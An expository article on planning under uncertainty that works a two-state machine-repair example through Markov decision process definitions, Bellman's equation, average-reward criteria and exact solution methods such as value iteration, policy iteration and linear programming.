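# Planning under uncertainty: Markov decision processes and decision analysis in AI, operations research and control

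## What a sequential decision problem is, and how each field writes it

In a sequential decision problem, a decision maker chooses actions one after another, the outcome of each action is uncertain, and each outcome affects later options and gains. Examples include a factory manager deciding every week whether to keep an ageing machine running, a doctor adjusting a treatment as test results come in, and an autopilot correcting for gusts. Planning under uncertainty is the study of how to choose well in such problems. Its standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP), named after Andrey Markov, a Russian mathematician who studied chains of random events in which each event depends only on the one before. Researchers in operations research (the mathematics of running organisations), control theory (the engineering of systems that regulate themselves), decision analysis and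 artificial intelligence all use this model or a close relative of it, mostly under different names.

### A machine that wears out

A machine is either Good or Worn, and once per period its owner decides what to do with it. This small example has most of the elements of a sequential decision problem.

| Condition | Action | Reward | Condition in the next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | run | 10 | Good with probability 0.8, Worn with probability 0.2 |
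| Worn | run | 4 | Worn |
| Worn | repair | −5 | Good |

The owner of a Worn machine must decide whether to repair it. Repair means paying 5 now instead of earning 4, a loss of 9. In return, the machine earns 10 rather than 4 in each later period until it wears out again, which takes five periods on average. With the discounting described below, repair is the better choice.

The machine's condition is the *state*, which is what the owner must know about the past to predict the future and evaluate choices. Running and repairing are the *actions*. The probabilities in the last column form the *transition model*. The number received in each period is the *reward*, and costs are negative rewards.

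A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state, whereas a fixed schedule ignores the state. If the owner scheduled a repair after five periods of running, the machine would still be Good about one time in three when the repair fell due (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and sometimes it would already have been Worn for several periods. Control engineers call the fixed schedule open-loop control and the rule that reacts to the state closed-loop or feedback control. Bellman (1954) argued for rules on practical grounds in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*. Comparing all possible sequences of decisions is impractical for problems of even moderate length, and unnecessary because someone who knows what to do in the current state doesn't yet need to know what the later decisions will be.

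The *horizon* is the number of periods that count. In *Planning Under Uncertainty*, Boutilier, Dean and Hanks distinguish a finite horizon of fixed length, an infinite one, and an indefinite one, where the process runs until it reaches a final state, such as a goal. The horizon can change the best policy. In the last period of a finite problem, repairing the machine is not worthwhile, because the repair costs 5 and its benefit would come only after the problem ends. The best action therefore depends on the period as well as the state.

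Over an infinite horizon, the total reward would be infinite under either policy, so it could not be used to rank them. The usual remedy is to multiply each reward by a *discount factor*, γ, once for every step of delay. In the machine example γ is 0.9, so income ten periods away counts for about a third of its face value, and no policy can be worth more than 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. This factor can represent an interest rate of about 11 per cent per period, or a 10 per cent chance each period that the factory closes for good.

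### The formal definition

An MDP consists of:

- a set $S$ of states, and for each state $s$ a set $A(s)$ of available actions;
- a transition model $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that the next state is $s'$ when the decision-maker takes action $a$ in state $s$;
- a reward function $r(s, a)$;
- a discount factor $\gamma$, and usually a probability distribution over the starting state.

For the machine, $S$ = {Good, Worn}, $A(\text{Good})$ = {run} and $A(\text{Worn})$ = {run, repair}. Only two policies do not depend on the date and involve no randomness. One always runs a Worn machine, and the other always repairs it.

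The *value function* of a policy $\pi$ gives the expected total of discounted rewards from each starting state:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \cdots \;\middle|\; \text{start in } s \,\right]$$

Here $R_t$ is the reward that arrives $t$ periods from now, and the subscript $\pi$ means that the policy picks every action.

If a Good machine runs for two periods, wears out in the second and goes in for repair in the third, those three periods contribute 10 + 0.9 × 10 − 0.81 × 5 = 14.95 to the discounted total. The value function is the average of this total over all such histories, each continued forever and weighted by its probability. Solving the MDP means finding a policy with the highest value from every state.

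The Markov assumption is that, given the present state and action, the earlier history adds nothing to the prediction of the next state. Büyüktahtakın (2026), in *Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty*, states that for a planner to safely replace the history with a summary, the available actions, the immediate cost and the probabilities of the next state must depend on the history only through that summary. A rule based on the state alone can then do as well as any rule based on the full history.

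Whether the assumption holds depends on how the modeller describes the system. If the risk of wear rose with every period of use, knowing that the machine was "Good" would not be enough to predict wear, and the modeller would have to add the machine's age to the state. Any process that depends on a limited stretch of its past can be made Markovian in this way, but the model then needs more states. The definition also assumes that the owner can see which state the machine is in. When the owner has only imperfect observations, such as a noise from the gearbox, the problem becomes a partially observable MDP (POMDP).

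### Planning with a model, learning without one

So far the owner knows every number in the table. *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2018) defines planning as solving the problem with a known mathematical model, and learning as solving it without one. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning in this sense, starts from the same MDP but lacks the transition model, the rewards or both, and uses data instead.

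The two tasks are less distinct than their definitions suggest. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) separates whether an algorithm has a model from whether it can jump between states at will. An owner with the table can work out on paper what a repair would do. An owner without the table, but with a workshop full of machines in both conditions, can try any action in any state and fill in the table by experiment. An owner with a single machine can find out what a repair does only after the machine has worn out, and pays for every mistake. This last case is the usual one in reinforcement learning. Learning this way requires that every state be reachable from every other, which holds for the machine because repair undoes wear.

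A learner needs many more trials when outcomes are random. If every action has one fixed outcome, trying each action once in each state reveals the whole model. The owner of the machine, however, needs about a hundred runs from the Good state to estimate the wear probability of 0.2 with a standard error of roughly 0.04.

Georgiev and colleagues also measured how much more time and how many more actions a program can need when it mixes learning with planning, using small grid mazes with fully predictable moves. One program explored the entire maze and then planned with Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds shortest paths. The other used Q-learning, which improves its estimates of long-run cost as it moves about. On one representative maze, exploring first was about 250 times as fast as the quickest version of Q-learning that reliably found the best cost from every state, and took about a forty-sixth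 of the actions. Exploring first works best in small mazes without chance, so these ratios should not carry over to problems with more states than anyone could visit.

### Where the formalisms came from

The theory of MDPs began at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in Santa Monica that worked for the US Air Force. Dreyfus's *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming* collects its founder's recollections. Bellman, then a number theorist at Stanford, spent the summer of 1949 at RAND and asked a colleague, Ed Paxson, what RAND was interested in. Paxson suggested multistage decision processes. By his own account, Bellman named his method *dynamic programming* to keep Charles Wilson, a Secretary of Defense who hated the word "research", from knowing that he was doing mathematics. The dates do not quite fit, because Bellman places the episode in the autumn of 1950 and was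 using the name in print by 1952, but Wilson took office only in 1953.

The machine example above is a simplified version of the problem that gave the MDP its name. *A Markovian Decision Process* (Bellman, 1957) considers a machine with several hidden sources of failure, whose owner must decide when to produce, inspect or replace parts. The state records, for each source of failure, how many items the machine has produced since that source was last inspected. The aim is to minimize the expected cost per item. Ronald Howard's 1960 book turned the theory into a practical method for finding the best policy, and MDPs became an established subject in operations research.

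Control theory's roots go back to the nineteenth century, when William Rowan Hamilton and Carl Jacobi found a continuous-time counterpart of Bellman's recursion for systems without chance. Bellman built dynamic programming for problems with chance, and later wrote that he should have seen its application to control several years earlier. The policy connected the two subjects, because it is what engineers mean by feedback. Around 1960 Rudolf Kalman made the state a central concept in control engineering and worked out the case of linear systems with quadratic costs, where the best control law has an exact formula. Bellman recalled in Dreyfus's collection that he had noticed the key equation himself and saved it for a student's thesis, which the student never wrote.

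Decision analysis developed in business schools and engineering departments during the 1960s. Howard Raiffa, working at Harvard with Robert Schlaifer, combined Bayesian statistics with utility theory and drew business problems as trees of decisions and chance events. Ronald Howard, who had already written a book on MDPs, named the field in 1966. Its practitioners focused more on single important decisions, such as whether to launch a product, than on decisions repeated many times.

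AI researchers adopted MDPs late. Classical AI planning assumed that every action has a known effect and looked for a sequence of actions guaranteed to reach a goal. In the first half of the 1990s, several groups began recasting planning problems as MDPs and borrowing solution methods from operations research. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999) brought this work together in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*. They showed that most AI planning models are special cases of MDPs. They also argued that MDPs were not more widely used because nobody had explained the connection properly and because AI researchers doubted that the methods could handle problems of realistic size.

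The doubt was reasonable, because the number of states grows quickly as facts are added. In Boutilier and colleagues' running example, an office robot fetches coffee, collects mail and tidies a laboratory. Five locations, five degrees of tidiness and four yes-or-no facts give 400 states. Ten more yes-or-no facts would give 409,600, and a full transition table for one action would then have about 168 billion entries. Boutilier and colleagues answered that such problems have structure (fetching coffee does not affect the mail) and that algorithms can find this structure when states are described by their features, as is usual in AI. Their survey shifted attention from whether planning problems are MDPs to which MDPs have enough structure to be solved.

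### The vocabularies and what lies behind them

| | AI and reinforcement learning | Operations research | Control theory | Decision analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | agent | decision-maker | controller | decision-maker |
| What is chosen | action | decision or action | control | decision or alternative |
| How the state changes | transition probabilities | transition matrix | system or plant equation | probabilities at chance nodes |
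| What counts | reward | reward or cost | cost | utility |
| The rule | policy | policy | control law | strategy |
| Long-run total | value function | value function | cost-to-go | expected utility at a node |

The symbols are easier to confuse than the words, because authors use the same letter for different things. Powell (2018) points out in *A unified framework for stochastic optimization* that $x$ stands for the decision in much of operations research and for the state in control. The lecture script *Optimal and Learning Control for Autonomous Robots* (2017) writes the discount factor as α, which other authors use for the learning rate. The notation of reinforcement learning has spread furthest. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, extends the same $s$, $a$, $r$ and $\pi$ to the training of language models from human feedback.

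Changing the sign turns costs into rewards, but discounting can change which plan is best. Planners in robotics and control often don't discount, and instead let the task end at a goal. Suppose waiting costs 1 per step, while a single step costing 11 reaches the goal. Without discounting, waiting forever has infinite cost, so the planner takes the step to the goal. At γ = 0.9, waiting forever costs only 10 in total, so the planner never moves. Georgiev and colleagues work out when discounting stops a planner from reaching its goal in this way, and recommend optimising the true cost instead of a discounted one.

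The fields also write uncertainty differently. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) compares two forms. In reinforcement learning, the next state is drawn from a distribution, $s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$. In control, it is the output of a deterministic function plus a disturbance, $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t) + \eta_t$. A function with a random input can reproduce any transition table. For example, the input can be a random number between 0 and 1, and a running Good machine wears out if the number is below 0.2. Adding noise to the function's output is more restrictive, and suits an aircraft in the wind far better than a machine that breaks. If Good is coded as 0 and Worn as 1, the noise would have to be absent whenever the machine is Worn, so its distribution would depend on the state.

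The fields also expect different kinds of problem. Decision analysts expect a handful of discrete choices over a few periods, and they often get the probabilities by questioning experts. Their usual tool, the decision tree, grows quickly: a tree covering twenty periods of the machine problem has over a million end points, although the machine never has more than two states. The operations researcher who writes an MDP also tends to build a small model by hand, leaving out features that seem irrelevant, and then treats the transition matrix as data. Warren Powell, himself an operations researcher, is scathing about treating the matrix this way. *The communities of sequential decision problems*, a history on his website, describes it as almost never computable in real applications, where states are vectors of many numbers. That is too harsh for models that an analyst has kept small on purpose,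 but it fits the freight fleets and supply networks that Powell has in mind. For such problems, which have many constraints and vector-valued decisions, many of his colleagues prefer stochastic programming, which George Dantzig started in 1955 and which optimises over an explicit set of scenarios.

Control engineers usually assume a state of a few continuous quantities, roughly known physics, and modest disturbances. Because a failed experiment on a physical plant breaks something, they have historically ranked stability above optimality and want a mathematical guarantee of stability, according to Vernade and colleagues. Reinforcement learning developed in simulators, where researchers can run millions of trials without damaging anything. Its researchers accept enormous state spaces, need only sampled transitions instead of a model, and judge methods by benchmark scores. AI planning researchers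 also expect large problems, but they start from a written description of actions and features. In the setting that Boutilier and colleagues describe, the person posing the problem has no analyst to simplify it, so the program must find a compact form itself.

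## Bellman's equation and the conditions it needs

Bellman built dynamic programming on the *principle of optimality*: whatever the first decision of an optimal policy, the later decisions must be optimal for the state it leads to. Suppose a plan for the machine made an avoidable mistake in some state that the machine might reach. The owner could follow the plan up to that state and then switch to a better continuation, which would raise the expected total, so the original plan was not optimal. A planner can therefore solve the last decision first and work backwards.

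### Working backwards from the last period

Let $V_k(s)$ be the highest expected total of discounted rewards from state $s$ with $k$ periods left, and let $V_0(s) = 0$. An action brings a reward now and leads to some state $s'$ with $k-1$ periods left. By the principle of optimality, the best continuation from there is worth $V_{k-1}(s')$. Averaging over the possible next states and choosing the best action gives the Bellman equation for a finite horizon:

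$$V_k(s) = \max_{a \in A(s)} \Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{k-1}(s') \Big\}$$

For the machine, with γ = 0.9, the first three steps are:

| Periods left | Good, run | Worn, run | Worn, repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | −5 |
| 2 | 17.92 | 7.6 | 4 |
| 3 | 24.27 | 10.84 | 11.13 |

The value of a Worn machine is the larger of the last two numbers in its row. With three periods left, repairing is worth −5 + 0.9 × 17.92 = 11.13, and running is worth 4 + 0.9 × 7.6 = 10.84. The owner should therefore repair a Worn machine when at least three periods remain, and otherwise keep running it.

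Over twenty periods, there are more than a million possible rules for whether to repair a Worn machine in each period. The recursion finds the best one with twenty comparisons. It also avoids a difficulty that Grand-Clément (2026) points out in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. The expected total contains products of the choices made in different states, so standard convex optimisation methods don't apply to it directly. Bellman's equation replaces this problem with a simple maximum in each state.

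### When there is no last period

With an infinite horizon, the number of periods left is always the same, so the index $k$ disappears:

$$V(s) = \max_{a \in A(s)} \Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big\}$$

The unknown $V$ now appears on both sides, but the equation still has exactly one solution. We can see why by treating the right-hand side as an update that turns a guess about the values into a new guess. For the machine, one update turns the guesses (0, 0) and (100, 100) into (10, 4) and (100, 94), which are 90 apart in each state. They are 81 apart after a second update and less than 1 apart after 44.

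The same thing happens in every discounted MDP. If two guesses differ by at most $d$ in any state, the expected next value of any action differs by at most $d$ too, because an average of differences can't exceed the largest of them. Discounting reduces this to $\gamma d$. If the value of every action moves by at most $\gamma d$, so does the value of the best one. Writing $TV$ for the updated guess, this means

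$$\max_s |TU(s) - TV(s)| \le \gamma \max_s |U(s) - V(s)|.$$

Mathematicians call such an update a *contraction*. A solution of Bellman's equation is a guess that the update leaves unchanged. Two solutions a distance $d$ apart would have to satisfy $d \le \gamma d$, which is possible only if $d = 0$, so there is at most one solution. A solution also exists, because repeated updates change the guess by less and less and converge to a limit. For the machine, the limit is 77.1 for Good and 64.4 for Worn. Running a Worn machine for one more period before repairing it would be worth only 4 + 0.9 × 64.4 = 62.0.

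The policy that picks the best action in every state of this solution is *stationary* (it doesn't depend on the date) and *deterministic* (it never randomises). Grand-Clément proves that no other policy does better, even one that uses the whole history or randomises. Suppose any policy controls the machine for one period, after which the owner receives the optimal value $V(s')$ of the next state. At best, the policy picks an action that attains the maximum in Bellman's equation, so the expected discounted total is at most $V(s)$. Randomising between actions can't raise this total, because an average never exceeds its largest term. Repeating the argument over $n$ periods shows that the policy's expected discounted rewards plus $\gamma^n$ times an expected final value are at most $V(s)$, and the final term shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. The stationary policy attains the bound $V(s)$ from every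 starting state $s$.

This result is useful in practice because a rule that depends on the whole history is hard to store, and Grand-Clément notes that a randomised rule for treating patients would be hard to explain to the people who must apply it.

### Average reward

An owner who cares equally about every period can drop the discount factor and maximise the *average reward*, also called the gain:

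$$g^{\pi}(s) = \lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, R_0 + R_1 + \cdots + R_{T-1} \;\middle|\; \text{start in } s \,\right]$$

*Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) traces this criterion to Howard's work of 1960. If the owner repairs the machine whenever it is Worn, each cycle has an average of five Good periods, which earn 50 in total, and one repair period, which costs 5. The gain is 45/6 = 7.5 per period. If the owner never repairs it, the machine eventually becomes permanently Worn and the gain is 4.

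An owner who discounts future rewards agrees with this ranking only if γ is high enough, because the benefit of repair comes late. The two policies tie at γ = 15/22, or about 0.68. At γ = 0.5, a Worn machine is worth 8 to an owner who never repairs it and only 3.6 to one who always does.

The criteria can also disagree in the other direction, because average reward does not depend on what happens in any finite stretch of time. If an owner runs a Worn machine for a thousand periods before the first repair and repairs promptly after that, the gain is still 7.5. At γ = 0.9, the delay reduces the value of the Worn machine from 64.4 to about 40.

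In 1962 David Blackwell proposed a stricter criterion that reconciles the two. A policy is *Blackwell-optimal* if it is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, explain why every finite MDP has such a policy. The value of a fixed policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so two policies either tie everywhere or tie at finitely many discount factors, and their ranking stays the same after the last tie. They also calculate, from the numbers in the model, a discount factor above which every discounted-optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal. Because Blackwell-optimal policies also maximise average reward, a planner can find one that does so with ordinary discounted methods, although most of these slow down as γ approaches 1.

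Average reward has a Bellman equation of its own. In the simplest case, where the best gain $g$ is the same from every state, it is

$$g + h(s) = \max_{a \in A(s)} \Big\{ r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, h(s') \Big\}.$$

Here $h$, the *bias*, measures how much more the owner collects in total by starting in one state rather than another. For the machine, $g$ = 7.5, $h$(Good) = 12.5 and $h$(Worn) = 0, so a Good machine is worth a one-off 12.5 more than a Worn one. The bias also limits the difference between the expected average over a finite number of periods and the gain. *When do discounted-optimal policies also optimize the gain?* (2023) gives a bound that puts the repairing owner's expected average over 100 periods within 12.5/100 = 0.125 of 7.5.

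The contraction argument fails here because there is no γ to shrink the errors. Guesses of 0 and 100 stay 100 apart forever, and adding any constant to $h$ gives another solution. Decisions that can't be undone add another difficulty. Suppose the owner can also exchange the Worn machine for a permanent rent of 6 per period. The best gain is still 7.5 before the exchange, but 6 after it. Zurek and Chen (2025), in *Faster Fixed-Point Methods for Multichain MDPs*, explain that such problems need two equations. The first ensures that the owner heads for the part of the problem with the highest gain, which here means refusing the exchange. The second optimises rewards and bias among the actions that keep this gain within reach.

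### What the recursion depends on

Bellman's equation depends on more than the Markov assumption. It also matters how the rewards combine into a total, and how the owner weighs uncertain totals against each other. Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026), in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, set out three conditions under which a recursion holds:

- **Prediction.** Some summary of the history, together with the action, gives the probabilities of the next state. The decision-maker must be able to update the summary step by step, without going back to the full record.
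- **Return.** The total splits into one contribution per step, joined by an operation such as addition. Each contribution may depend on the past only through a summary of the same kind.
- **Averaging.** The rule that turns an uncertain total into a single number must give the same answer whether the decision-maker applies it once to the whole future or in stages. A reward that is already certain must also separate from the rest. Under ordinary addition, for example, a certain extra 5 must raise the result by 5.

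The expected value meets the averaging condition because an average of averages is the overall average and a constant can be moved outside an average. If all three conditions hold for the same summary, the value of a policy satisfies a recursion. For the best policy, Rosas and colleagues also require that a better continuation never lowers the overall value.

The prediction condition fails for the machine if, say, damp summers double the risk of wear. The modeller can fix this by adding the month to the state, which gives the model 24 states. Adding the machine's age works the same way when wear rises with age. If the owner can't see the machine's condition, the summary is a belief state, a probability distribution over the possible conditions.

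The return condition fails if, for example, the manufacturer pays for the first repair only. The reward for repairing then depends on whether the owner has already used the offer, and adding that fact to the state restores the recursion. Reward machines, which Rosas and colleagues cite, do this more generally. They are small automata that track progress through a task, so that a robot can earn a reward for delivering coffee only after fetching it.

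The averaging condition can fail even when the state is complete. Some cautious decision-makers judge a plan by the average of its worst outcomes, a measure called conditional value at risk. In one example, a coin toss pays 60 on tails. On heads, the player chooses between a sure 40 and a second toss that pays 30 or 100. The player judges plans by the average over the worst half of the outcomes.

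Before the first toss, the plan to gamble after heads scores 45, because its worst half is equally split between 30s and 60s. The plan to take the sure 40 after heads scores 40. Once heads has come up, the worst half of the gamble is 30, so the sure 40 scores higher under the same rule. The second part of the best plan is no longer optimal when the player reaches it, so the principle of optimality fails.

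Rosas and colleagues recover a recursion here by changing the probabilities so that all the weight falls on the worst half. The new weights depend on which outcomes are worst under a given plan. In the game, the weights for the gambling plan remove the chance of 100, which makes the sure 40 look better than the gamble. The method therefore evaluates a plan the player already has, but does not by itself find the best one. Enlarging the state works better in this example. If the player fixes a target of 60 in advance, tracks the winnings so far and minimises the expected shortfall below the target, the gamble is the better choice both before and after heads. After heads, its expected shortfall is 15, against 20 for the sure payment. The player still has to find the right target by solving the problem for several targets.

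### Powell's definition of a state

If the machine's wear depends on the month and the manufacturer pays for the first repair, the common summary has 2 × 12 × 2 = 48 states. *On State Variables, Bandit Problems and POMDPs* (Powell, 2020) defines a state variable as a function of the history that is necessary and sufficient to compute the rewards, the constraints and the transition to the next state, given whatever new information arrives. It follows that all "properly modeled systems are Markovian". On this view, the machine was Markovian all along, and a modeller who left out the month got the state wrong. Powell complains that most books on sequential decisions never properly define a state variable, with control engineering textbooks the main exception.

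One of Powell's examples is a battery used to buy and sell electricity. If tomorrow's price depends on the last three prices, many authors would call the price process history-dependent. Powell puts all three prices in the state, along with the energy in the battery. If a wind farm supplies the energy and the model uses a forecast for the next hour, the state must also include that forecast. The model must then describe how the forecast will change, which requires the current forecast for the hour after, and so on to the end of the planning period. A 24-hour plan adds 24 numbers to the state.

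The claim is correct largely because of how Powell defines a state. Rosas and colleagues make the same point in its extreme form when they note that any process is Markovian if its state is the entire past. No state repeats in such a model, so the recursion runs over a tree of all possible histories and saves little computation. Powell's requirement that the information in a state be "necessary" excludes irrelevant facts, but it doesn't limit how many facts are relevant.

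His example of a flu campaign shows how quickly the state grows. A planner who estimates how common the disease is needs two numbers, the estimate and its precision. Adding the stock of vaccine, the temperature and the humidity makes five. If the planner shares out vaccine among 500 regions, the estimates, their precisions and the stock alone make 1,001. With ten possible levels for each number, a table of values has 100 entries in the first version, 100,000 in the second and 10 to the power of 1,001 in the third. Bellman's equation holds in all three, but the third is too large to solve by filling in a table.

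A Markovian model also doesn't guarantee a recursion for every objective. The coin game is Markovian by Powell's definition, since the result of the first toss determines everything about the future, but the worst-half rule still violates the principle of optimality.

Powell pairs his claim with an apparently opposite one, that all models of real problems are possibly non-Markovian. He imagines a graduate student who writes a flu simulator in which infections depend on the temperature and on the number of cases 24 periods earlier. The student then writes a simpler model for the planner, based on the last three case counts and the latest vaccinations. The student knows this model leaves out relevant history, but the planner, who sees only the data, may have no statistical grounds for rejecting it. Whether a problem is Markovian and whether a policy is optimal therefore both depend on the model.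 Adding the missing history would make the planner's policy better suited to the real epidemic but harder to compute.

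## Exact solution methods and how long they take

Because Bellman's equation contains a maximum, a planner cannot solve it as a system of linear equations. The three standard alternatives are *value iteration*, which improves a guess about the values until it converges; *policy iteration*, which improves a policy; and *linear programming*, which replaces the maximum with a set of inequalities. All three give the same answer for the machine, but their running times depend differently on the size of the problem and the discount factor.

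### Value iteration

Value iteration starts with a guess and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of Bellman's equation to it. If the first guess is zero everywhere, this is the same calculation as working backwards from a last period, so the best choice is to run a Worn machine with one or two periods left and repair it with three or more. Repairing costs 9 more than running and its benefit arrives a period later, so it is worthwhile only if a Good machine is worth at least 9/0.9 = 10 more than a Worn one. The first three guesses, beginning with zero, put this difference at 0, 6 and 10.32, so the switch to repairing comes at the third update.

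After three updates the policy is already right, although the values are still far below the true 77.1 and 64.4. The planner has no way of knowing this and needs a rule for when to stop. Suppose the latest update changed no value by more than δ. Because the update is a contraction, the next one changes no value by more than γδ, the one after that by no more than γ²δ, and so on. All the changes still to come add up to at most γδ/(1 − γ). Writing $V^*$ for the true optimal values, this gives

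$$\max_s |V_{k+1}(s) - V^*(s)| \;\le\; \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\, \max_s |V_{k+1}(s) - V_k(s)|.$$

A policy that picks the best action according to $V_{k+1}$ loses at most twice this amount. An owner who wants values within 0.1 of the true values must continue until no value changes by more than 0.1/9, or about 0.011, in an update. That happens at the 63rd update, when the actual error is 0.095, so the bound is nearly exact here.

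Value iteration slows down as the discount factor approaches 1. Halving the error takes about 7 updates at γ = 0.9, 69 at γ = 0.99 and 693 at γ = 0.999.

The stopping rule limits the loss, but it doesn't prove that the policy is optimal, which can take much longer if two actions are nearly tied. With the other numbers unchanged, repairing a Worn machine and running it are equally good when a repair costs 107/7, or about 15.2857. Value iteration first selects repair at the 14th update if the repair costs 15, at the 26th if it costs 15.28, and at the 44th if it costs 15.2857, although the problem still has only two states and three actions. More generally, Graur, Sidford and Tu (2026) note in *Randomization for Faster Exact Optimization of Discounted Markov Decision Processes* that nobody knows a target accuracy, in terms of the problem's parameters, that is always fine enough to reveal an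 optimal policy.

### Policy iteration

The practical method in Ronald Howard's 1960 book was policy iteration, which alternates between two steps. The planner first *evaluates* the current policy by solving a set of equations for the value of each state. These equations are linear because the policy already fixes the action in each state, so there is no maximum to take over actions. The planner then *improves* the policy by choosing, in every state, the action that looks best according to those values.

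Suppose the owner starts with the policy "never repair". A Worn machine earns 4 forever, so its value is 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40. The value of a Good machine satisfies $V = 10 + 0.72V + 0.18 \times 40$, which gives 61.4. Repairing a Worn machine once and then never again is worth −5 + 0.9 × 61.4 = 50.3, which is more than 40, so the new policy repairs Worn machines. Under this policy, a Good machine is worth 77.1 and a Worn one 64.4. Running a Worn machine once before returning to the new policy is worth 62.0, which is less than 64.4, so the policy is optimal after a single change.

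The new policy is worth 64.4, more than the 50.3 calculated for a one-off repair, because it repairs the machine every time it wears out. In general, the new policy is at least as good as the old one in every state, and strictly better in at least one unless the old policy was already optimal. The method therefore never returns to a policy it has left. Since there are finitely many policies, it eventually stops at an exact optimum. Near-ties don't delay the method in the machine example. Even when a repair costs 15.2857 and the first comparison is between 40.00001 and 40, the policy changes at once.

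Howard's method changes the action in every state where it finds an improvement. Another version uses *Dantzig's rule*, which George Dantzig devised for linear programming, and changes only the state with the largest improvement before evaluating again. The two versions are the same for the machine, because only the Worn state offers a choice. In larger problems, one version can take far more steps than the other.

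### Linear programs and discounted visits

A linear program minimises or maximises a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities. To write an MDP this way, the planner looks for values that are at least as high as what every action offers. An update can only lower such values, and repeated updates converge to $V^*$, so they can't lie below $V^*$ anywhere. The optimal values are therefore the lowest ones that satisfy all the inequalities. For an owner who starts with a Good machine, the program is:

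$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise} \quad & V(\text{Good}) \\
\text{subject to} \quad & V(\text{Good}) \ge 10 + 0.72\,V(\text{Good}) + 0.18\,V(\text{Worn}) \\
& V(\text{Worn}) \ge 4 + 0.9\,V(\text{Worn}) \\
& V(\text{Worn}) \ge -5 + 0.9\,V(\text{Good})
\end{aligned}
$$

The solution is again 77.1 and 64.4. At the solution, the inequalities for running a Good machine and repairing a Worn one hold with equality, and these are the actions of the optimal policy.

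Every linear program has a partner, its *dual*, and when an optimum exists the two have the same optimal value. The unknowns of the dual are *discounted visit counts*. The count $x(s,a)$ is the expected number of times that the owner takes action $a$ in state $s$, where a visit $t$ periods from now counts as γᵗ. The visits to each state must equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere. Writing $x_G$ for running a Good machine, and $x_{\text{run}}$ and $x_{\text{rep}}$ for running and repairing a Worn one, the dual is:

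$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise} \quad & 10\,x_G + 4\,x_{\text{run}} - 5\,x_{\text{rep}} \\
\text{subject to} \quad & x_G = 1 + 0.9\,(0.8\,x_G + x_{\text{rep}}) \\
& x_{\text{run}} + x_{\text{rep}} = 0.9\,(0.2\,x_G + x_{\text{run}}) \\
& x_G,\; x_{\text{run}},\; x_{\text{rep}} \ge 0
\end{aligned}
$$

| Policy | Good, run | Worn, run | Worn, repair | Discounted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never repair | 3.57 | 6.43 | 0 | 61.4 |
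| always repair | 8.47 | 0 | 1.53 | 77.1 |

The counts in each row add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Under the optimal policy, the Good state adds 8.47 × 10 to the total reward and repairs subtract 1.53 × 5.

The possible visit counts for the machine form a line segment with these two policies at its ends, and the points in between correspond to policies that randomise. In larger problems the segment becomes a *polytope*, a flat-sided body in many dimensions. If every state has some chance of being the starting state, each corner of the polytope is one deterministic policy, and each edge joins two policies that differ in one state. Dantzig's *simplex method* solves linear programs by moving along the edges from corner to corner, so policy iteration with Dantzig's rule is the simplex method applied to an MDP. Howard's version changes many actions at once, so it can move between corners that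 no edge joins.

### Running time at a fixed discount factor

$N$ is the number of states in a problem, and $M$ is the total number of actions available across those states. The machine has $N$ = 2 and $M$ = 3. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time is bounded by a polynomial in the length of the input. Since the input includes every digit of every number, a polynomial algorithm may take more steps when the prices have more decimals, as value iteration did in the near-tie example.

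An algorithm is *strongly polynomial*, by the standard definition, if the number of additions, multiplications, divisions and comparisons it uses is at most polynomial in the dimensions of the problem, however long the input numbers are (Dadush, Koh and colleagues, 2026, *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity*). A stricter version also requires the numbers in the calculation to stay reasonably short. Without that condition, an algorithm could do a huge amount of work in a few operations. For example, squaring the number 3 fifty times takes only fifty multiplications, but the result has more than 500 trillion digits.

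MDPs can be solved in polynomial time because they can be written as linear programs, which have had polynomial algorithms since 1979. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) note in *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs* that this polynomial-time result holds for any discount factor, whereas Yinyu Ye's strongly polynomial bound requires a fixed one. Ye proved his bound for a specialised linear programming method in 2005 and for policy iteration in 2011.

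The proof for policy iteration works by showing that bad actions disappear for good. Define the *loss* of an action as the cost of taking it once and acting optimally afterwards. Running a Worn machine has a loss of 64.4 − 62.0 = 2.4. Now take any policy that isn't optimal, and let ℓ be the largest loss among its actions. Three facts are enough:

- The policy makes at most one mistake per period, so its value falls short of the optimum by at most ℓ/(1 − γ) in any state.
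- Any policy that still contains the worst action falls short by at least ℓ in the state where it uses that action.
- Each round of Howard's method reduces the largest shortfall to at most γ times what it was.

After $k$ rounds, where $\gamma^k < 1 - \gamma$, the shortfall is below $\ell$ in every state, so the worst action of the original policy can never return. This takes 22 rounds at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 459 at $\gamma = 0.99$. Every state keeps at least one optimal action, so at most $M - N$ actions can be eliminated this way, and the total number of rounds is at most $k(M - N)$. This bound does not depend on the size or precision of the rewards. For the machine, the bound is 22 rounds, but there was only one change.

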